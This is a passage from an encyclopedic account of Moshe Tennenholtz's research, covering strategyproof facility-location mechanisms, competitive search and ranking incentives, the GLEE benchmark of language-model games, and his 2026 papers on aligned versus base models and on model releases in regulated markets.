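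In October 2011, Microsoft and the Technion announced a joint research centre for electronic commerce on the university's Haifa campus, with Tennenholtz as its head. Microsoft committed $1.5 million over five years. In *Israel Collaboration Takes Shape*, Rob Knies called it the first academic research programme in Israel to involve Microsoft Research. The centre was to fund basic research in computer science, artificial intelligence, game theory, economics and psychology, including work on online advertising and commerce on social networks. Technion quoted Boaz Golany, dean of Tennenholtz's faculty, as saying that large companies expose university researchers to significant challenges.

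### Mechanism design without money

Mechanism design means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a desired outcome. The designer usually wants people to report their preferences truthfully, and often uses payments to achieve this. But payments are sometimes illegal or unethical, as with organ donation and political decisions, and they can be hard to arrange online. In *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, Ariel Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) proposed avoiding payments by accepting a worse outcome, and measuring how much worse it was. They had released an early version in November 2008.

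Their main example is where to put a public facility, such as a library, on a street. Suppose one person lives at 0 and another at 1, and the designer wants to keep the longest walk as short as possible. The best location is the midpoint, 0.5, which gives both people a walk of 0.5. But the designer has to ask them where they live. If the person at 1 claims to live at 2, the midpoint of the reports moves to 1, where that person actually lives.

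A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying. One strategyproof rule puts the library at the leftmost reported address. The person at 0 has no reason to lie, and the person at 1 can only move the library further away by lying. But the longest walk is now 1, twice the optimum.

No deterministic rule can guarantee a better factor than this 2. Suppose one could, and that it picks 0.5 when the reports are 0 and 1.

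1. Now let the second person really live at 0.5. The best possible longest walk is 0.25, so to stay below twice that, the rule must put the library strictly between 0 and 0.5.
2. The second person can report 1 instead. The reports are then 0 and 1 again, so the library goes to 0.5, exactly where that person lives.

The agent benefits from lying, so the rule is not strategyproof. A similar argument works if the rule picks some other point for the reports 0 and 1.

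Procaccia and Tennenholtz's second rule does better by using chance. It chooses the leftmost address with probability 1/4, the rightmost with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2. With people at 0 and 1, the longest walk is 1 with probability 1/2 and 0.5 otherwise, so it averages 0.75, which is 3/2 of the optimum. If the person at 1 claims to live at 2, the library goes to 0 or 2 with probability 1/4 each and to 1 with probability 1/2. That person's average walk is 0.5, the same as if they had told the truth. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that the rule is strategyproof for any number of people, even against groups who coordinate their lies, and that no strategyproof rule has a better ratio than 3/2.

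Much depends on the designer's goal. Economists already knew that, with one library, choosing the median address minimizes total walking distance and is strategyproof. With two libraries, even this goal becomes difficult, because the best division of the street into two neighbourhoods depends on the reported addresses, and people can gain by misreporting theirs to change it.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz chose these small problems because classic impossibility theorems rule out any reasonable strategyproof rule in less structured settings. They acknowledged that a few earlier papers had built mechanisms of this kind without presenting them as a general approach. Zhou and Cheng (2015), in *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games*, credited the pair with first proposing that approximation could replace payments. Other researchers have since applied the idea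 to dividing goods, matching, scheduling and elections in which the voters are also the candidates. Work on the original problem continues, and *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility* (2026) studies a street that already has one facility.

In related work on ranking, Tennenholtz and several colleagues adapted the axioms of voting theory to web pages and recommendations. They proved that no trust-based recommendation system can satisfy all of a short list of natural requirements, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable.

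### Honours and editorships

Most of Tennenholtz's major honours came in the decade from 2010.

- The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence elected him a fellow in 2010. AAAI cited his contributions to multi-agent systems "and beyond", and his "extraordinary service to the AI community".
- He became an Economic Theory Fellow in 2011. SAET's *Economic Theory Fellows*, the list kept by the Society for the Advancement of Economic Theory, gives having substantially advanced economic theory as the main qualification. Monderer joined the list in 2022.
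- He won the 2012 Autonomous Agents Research Award for his contributions to the foundations of multi-agent systems. The citation in ACM SIGAI's *Moshe Tennenholtz (2012 Autonomous Agents Research Award)* names social laws, auctions, multi-agent learning, social choice, reputation and ranking systems, and program equilibrium.
- He and Yoav Shoham shared the Allen Newell Award for 2012, which ACM (2013) announced on April 9, 2013. The award recognized their work where computer science, game theory and economics meet, especially on multi-agent systems and social coordination.
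- He received the John McCarthy Award in 2016, as its second winner. IJCAI's *25th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave as the reason his research and leadership in multi-agent systems and in the interaction between AI and game theory. The award is for mid-career researchers, typically 15 to 25 years after the doctorate.
- The Association for Computing Machinery made him a fellow in 2019, "for contributions to AI and algorithmic game theory", according to the bibliography site csauthors.net.

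Tennenholtz told Microsoft that the Newell Award was the recognition he was most proud of. He had not expected it, and did not know why the committee's chair was calling. He saw a link between Newell's "knowledge level", which describes programs by their knowledge and goals, and his own work on mental-level modelling and on axioms for internet algorithms.

He served a term as editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. By 2008 he was also an associate editor of the game theory journal *Games and Economic Behavior* and of *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, and sat on the editorial board of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

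He told Knies, in *Tennenholtz Wins Multi-Agent Award*, that the main reason he won the 2012 Autonomous Agents award was probably that he had been among the first to work between artificial intelligence and game theory. He distinguished applying one field to the other, which was common, from work that bridged the two, in which he included program equilibrium.

In the same interview, Tennenholtz said that online services were reshaping social and economic structures, and that he wanted to understand and design such services. He warned against relying only on data analysis, because a service often shapes the data it produces. For example, an online shop that lists the cheapest offer first will collect data on sellers who compete on price. Those data are of little use for predicting what the same sellers would do if the shop ranked offers by quality, so the designer also needs a model of what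 the sellers want.

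## From search engines to language models and AI regulation, 2017–2026

In July 2017, Tennenholtz started "Mechanism Design for Data Science", a project on search engines, recommendation systems and other algorithms that rank or predict. The European Research Council gave it an Advanced Grant of €2,493,705, according to Opendata, web and dolomites' *Mechanism Design for Data Science*. Designers of such algorithms usually treat their data as fixed, but Tennenholtz wanted to account for the people who produce the data and change it once they see what the algorithm rewards. One of his main techniques was mechanism design without money, which he had worked on earlier with Procaccia.

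The project produced 52 papers and ended in June 2024, according to the final report on the *Mechanism Design for Data Science* page of CORDIS, the EU's research database. Tennenholtz still holds the Sondheimer chair, and Technion lists him as vice dean for research. His faculty, formerly Industrial Engineering and Management, is now the Faculty of Data and Decision Sciences.

### Judging a ranking by the pages it produces

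Most search engines rank pages by how likely each is to be relevant to the query, a rule called the probability ranking principle. Under mild assumptions, no other rule serves users better as long as the pages stay the same, but publishers who want a higher rank rewrite their pages.

Tennenholtz studied the consequences with Oren Kurland, a Technion specialist in information retrieval. *Rethinking Search Engines and Recommendation Systems* (Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2019) describes a publisher whose page combines common information with some that appears nowhere else. The publisher cares most about searches for the common information, where more focused pages rank higher, so it deletes the unique information. People searching for the common information get a slightly better page, but nobody can find the unique information any more. A ranking rule can order the existing pages perfectly and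 still leave users worse off, so one has to judge it by the pages that publishers will write in response.

Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, had modelled this as a game between publishers who choose their topics. They compared ranking rules by the "price of anarchy", which is the highest total user satisfaction that publishers could produce, divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. A value of 1 means that publishers' self-interest does not reduce users' total satisfaction.

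Tennenholtz and Kurland's example has two authors, each of whom writes one page on one of two topics. The table adds illustrative numbers.

| | Searches | Author 1's quality | Author 2's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Topic A** | 51 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Topic B** | 49 | 1 | 0.1 |

An author whose page ranks first for a topic earns the page's quality times the number of searches, and users gain the same amount. If the engine ranks by quality, author 1 comes first on either topic and chooses A, which earns 51, over B, which would earn 49. Author 2 cannot come first on A, so they write a poor page on B and earn 4.9. The total is 55.9. If the authors swapped topics, the total would be 49 + 45.9 = 94.9. The price of anarchy, the ratio of the second total to the first, is therefore about 1.7.

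Some randomness in the ranking can fix this. Suppose when both authors write about the same topic, the engine puts author 2's page first one time in five. Author 2 now prefers A even if author 1 writes about it too, since a fifth of 45.9 is 9.2, which is more than 4.9. Author 1 would get only 40.8 by competing on A, so author 1 moves to B and gets 49. The total rises to 94.9, and the engine never has to show the worse page first, because each topic now has only one page.

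Ben Basat and colleagues proposed a ranking rule for pages that cover several topics. The rule sometimes swaps two pages of similar relevance if the lower-ranked one is broader, and it has a better price of anarchy than ranking by relevance alone. Ranking by relevance alone is optimal if every page has a single topic and all publishers write equally well about everything.

In the model, the engine identifies relevant pages without error, only the top result matters, and publishers gain exactly when users do. Tennenholtz and Kurland acknowledged that publishers' and users' interests can differ in practice. The example is therefore better evidence that relevance ranking can fail than that any particular random rule would improve a real search engine.

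### Copying the winner

Real publishers don't know the ranking rule, but they can see which pages rank first. Tennenholtz, Kurland and their colleagues showed that imitating past winners is an equilibrium strategy in a model of this situation. They then tested the prediction on students, who wrote short texts for given queries, saw the ranking after each round and revised their work. Frequent winners earned bonus points towards their course grade. As predicted, the students made their texts more like the earlier winners.

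*Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) reviewed the results of later competitions, in which the researchers put a text of their own at the top of the ranking. When the planted text covered only one aspect of the query, the students' texts shifted towards that aspect. When it was short, the students shortened theirs. When it contained the query's words but was irrelevant, fewer and fewer of the students' texts were relevant. Kurland and Tennenholtz warned that a publisher could spread fake news or hate speech by getting one bad page to the top and letting others copy it.

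These were small classroom experiments. A study of old web snapshots also found that highly ranked pages had become more alike over time, but the researchers noted that this could have other causes.

One remedy is to reward pages for being different. A common method gives a page extra credit for covering aspects of the query that higher-ranked pages miss. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) found that such rewards make each publisher's best page depend on what the others have written. In quite a few cases there is no equilibrium, so publishers may keep rewriting indefinitely. According to *The Search for Stability* (2025), plain relevance ranking can have the same problem when publishers also want to stay close to their original documents. Reinman and colleagues showed how to construct ranking rules that reward diversity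 and guarantee an equilibrium.

### Rival algorithms and unwilling explorers

The project also dealt with competition between the algorithms themselves. Suppose 40% of the users who type a query want page 1, 35% want page 2 and 25% want page 3. The standard ranking is 1, 2, 3. A rival engine that ranks them 2, 3, 1 places the desired page higher for 60% of users, although the largest group has to scroll to the bottom. Tennenholtz and Omer Ben-Porat applied this idea to prediction and devised a method for predicting more accurately than a given rival in as many cases as possible. The method clearly beat standard regression methods in such contests.

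In another part of the project, Tennenholtz returned to the conflict between exploring and exploiting. An R-max agent is programmed to try unknown actions, but a recommendation system has to rely on its users to try unknown products, and they may refuse if they suspect that the advice mainly serves to collect information. Tennenholtz and his co-authors showed that a system can still get close to the best result it could achieve with willing users, even if each user sees what many others choose, as long as most users cannot see what most of the others choose.

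In the final report, Tennenholtz called the work on competitive search "definitely a breakthrough". He believed the work on recommendations had changed how groups in industry think, though he named no company. He noted that this work lacked an experimental framework like the one for search. The third achievement he singled out was the study of games played in natural language, which he had not planned.

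### Games in natural language

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark containing three families of two-player games. Tennenholtz built it with a group that included Eilam Shapira and Roi Reichart, both at the Technion. Economic models usually reduce an offer to a number, but in *GLEE* an offer can also come with an argument. A player who proposes a 40–60 split might praise the other side's expertise or point to their own earlier investment, and the other side may then respond differently to the same split.

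- **Bargaining:** the players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which loses value with each round of delay.
- **Negotiation:** a buyer and a seller take turns proposing a price for one item.
- **Persuasion:** a seller who knows a product's quality tries to convince a buyer who does not, usually over many rounds.

GLEE scores outcomes for efficiency and fairness. In bargaining, fairness is 1 − 4(*p* − 0.5)², where *p* is one player's share. Suppose Alice offers Bob 40 out of 100, and each round of delay reduces the value by 10%. If Bob accepts, efficiency is 1 and fairness is 0.96. If he refuses and they agree on equal shares in the next round, each gets 45, so fairness rises to 1 and efficiency falls to 0.9.

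The dataset has 587,000 decisions by 13 language models in more than 80,000 games, plus games between models and people. No model was best overall, and a model's results depended strongly on its opponent. People did either better than every model or worse than every model, depending on the game and their role in it.

### Do aligned models predict people better?

Researchers increasingly use language models as stand-ins for people in surveys and experiments, and nearly all of them use aligned models. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses "aligned" to mean that a developer trained the model further after it learned to predict text, typically on examples of good answers and on human preferences between answers. A base model is the same model before that training. Alignment in this sense is narrower than safety, which the study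 did not test.

The three researchers compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models, each pair from a single provider, on 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. Most of the games came from GLEE. The rest were ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and of a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes.

For each decision, a model received the rules and the conversation up to that point. The researchers read off the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers as its next word. If "accept" had a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, they rescaled the two to sum to 1, so the predicted chance of acceptance was 0.6. In each pair, the model whose predictions correlated more strongly with the human decisions won. The researchers excluded a comparison if either model assigned the possible answers less than 80% of its probability on average, or if both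 correlations were below 0.3.

| Human decisions | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All games of several rounds** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the games of several rounds, base models won almost ten times as many comparisons as aligned models. Each model had received the prompt format it was built for, but this does not explain the result, because base models still won about five to one when both had plain text or both had the aligned model's chat format. In bargaining and negotiation, the researchers also tried ten usable variants of the prompt, including one that asked the model to predict what a human would do and others that described the player as selfish or fair-minded. Base models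 won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

Aligned models did better on the two other datasets. One had about 93,000 decisions from 2,416 games that people played only once, and aligned models did better on all 12 types of game. The other had 1,001 choices between lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) or an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1).

Shapira and colleagues explained the pattern by the difference between how people should act and how they do act. In one-shot games, people's choices were fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, and so were the aligned models' predictions. Over several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and return favours, which the raters who shape an aligned model may not approve of. In the standard theory of preference training, the probability of an answer *x* changes as follows:

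*p*<sub>aligned</sub>(*x*) ∝ *p*<sub>base</sub>(*x*) · *e*<sup>*r*(*x*)/*β*</sup>

Here *r* is the reward for the answer, and *β* sets how closely the model must stay to its base version. Suppose a base model assigns acceptance and refusal a probability of 50% each, matching their frequencies among real players. If the reward for acceptance is higher than the reward for refusal by *β*, the probability of acceptance rises to 73%, and the prediction gets worse.

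The results fit this explanation, and they count against the simpler idea that the extra training just damages a model, since aligned models would then lose everywhere. But besides being shorter than the other games, the one-shot games are textbook cases that probably appear often in training data, and the researchers compared predictions for them with the average choice of many people instead of with single decisions. A fairer test is the first round of the GLEE games, before the players have any history. Aligned models won there by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. The reversal is convincing in bargaining, but the first-round leads in negotiation and persuasion are small enough to be chance.

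The main result covers 235 of 480 possible comparisons, because the rest failed the researchers' filters. Base models still won a majority under every other threshold the researchers tried. The 235 comparisons are not independent, since 97 involve models from the Qwen family, so the reported *p*-value of less than 10<sup>−40</sup> overstates the certainty. The human players all faced language models, although the GLEE players did not know this. All 120 pairs have openly available weights, because developers of closed models do not release the base versions. The gap between base and aligned models grew with model size among those tested, but this does not show how large the gap is in the leading commercial models.

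On this evidence, a base model is better for simulating repeated bargaining, and an aligned model is better for simulating single decisions.

### A model that nobody uses

In August 2026, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart wrote *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, which studies how a regulated market is affected when a company releases a new language model without considering the markets in which people might use it. Shapira conceived the project, did the analysis and drafted the paper, while Tennenholtz and Reichart supervised the work and revised the paper.

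In their model, Alice and Bob each choose a language model to play for them. A regulator first sets the rules, such as whether messages are allowed, how many rounds there are and what the players know about each other. To choose them, the regulator works out which language models Alice and Bob would pick in equilibrium under each set of rules, and selects the set with the fairest or most efficient result. The payoffs come from the GLEE data.

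The paper's main example is a bargaining game with a regulator who wants fairness. Four models are available at first, and Alice then releases a fifth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Bob can use too.

| | Before the release | After it, old rules | After it, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's model** | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| **Bob's model** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
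| **Alice's payoff** | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| **Bob's payoff** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| **Fairness** | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.990 |

Under the old rules, neither player knew how much delay cost the other. If the regulator kept these rules, Alice would switch to Gemini 1.5 Pro and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore tells both players each other's costs of delay, which raises fairness to 0.990. Neither player then wants to use Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its release has still raised Alice's payoff from 0.49 to 0.52 and lowered Bob's from 0.50 to 0.46.

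Shapira and colleagues call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect. Once the model is released, both players do better under the new rules than under the old ones, so the regulator has not made a mistake. Bob still loses because Alice could use the model, much as the outsider in *K-Implementation* can steer two users with promises that cost nothing.

To measure how common this is, the researchers examined every way of adding one of the 13 GLEE models to a smaller set of the others, which gave 53,079 comparisons for each family of games and each of the regulator's two goals. The old rules were no longer the best after 43% to 53% of releases. Many releases helped one player and hurt the other, and in up to about three in ten of these cases, the regulator changed the rules and nobody used the new model.

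Across the benchmark, giving the regulator the power to ban a single model made the effect more common for every type of game and both goals, although in the example, banning Gemini 1.5 Pro would restore the original result. With fairness as the goal, the effect's share of the cases in which the players' payoffs moved in opposite directions rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining and from 12.8% to 23.3% in negotiation. With efficiency as the goal, it rose from 18.3% to 35.7% in persuasion.

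This happens because the regulator can also use the ban before the release. If it is already banning an older model, it must choose after the release between keeping that ban and banning the new model instead, and each option may call for different rules. Having this power cannot lower the regulator's own score, since it can always ban nothing. But the power gives a release more ways to change the regulator's policy, and with it the players' payoffs. The effect eventually becomes rarer as the number of permitted bans grows.

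These figures come from a benchmark, and Shapira and colleagues stress that the results do not show that the effect has occurred in a real market. The comparisons all reuse the same 13 models, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Each pair of models played an average of about 17 games under each set of rules, so the estimated payoffs are noisy, but the equilibrium calculation treats them as exact. "Manipulation" in the title also describes a possibility, because nobody in the paper's model decides whether a release would benefit them. Shapira and colleagues make a good case that regulators should review market rules when important new models appear, but their percentages are a poor guide to how often real releases will have this effect.

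### Statements on AI and society

In the final report on his European grant, Tennenholtz called the problem of incentives "crucial to our society, as it moves into AI systems controlled by interested parties". He warned that honest people pursuing their own interests can make online systems work badly, even without spam or security breaches. In 2022, he and Kurland compared the study of biased ranking rules to the concerns behind a US bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, but took no position on the bill. Tennenholtz does not give his personal view of catastrophic AI risk or of any particular AI law in the grant report or in his two 2026 papers with Shapira and Reichart.
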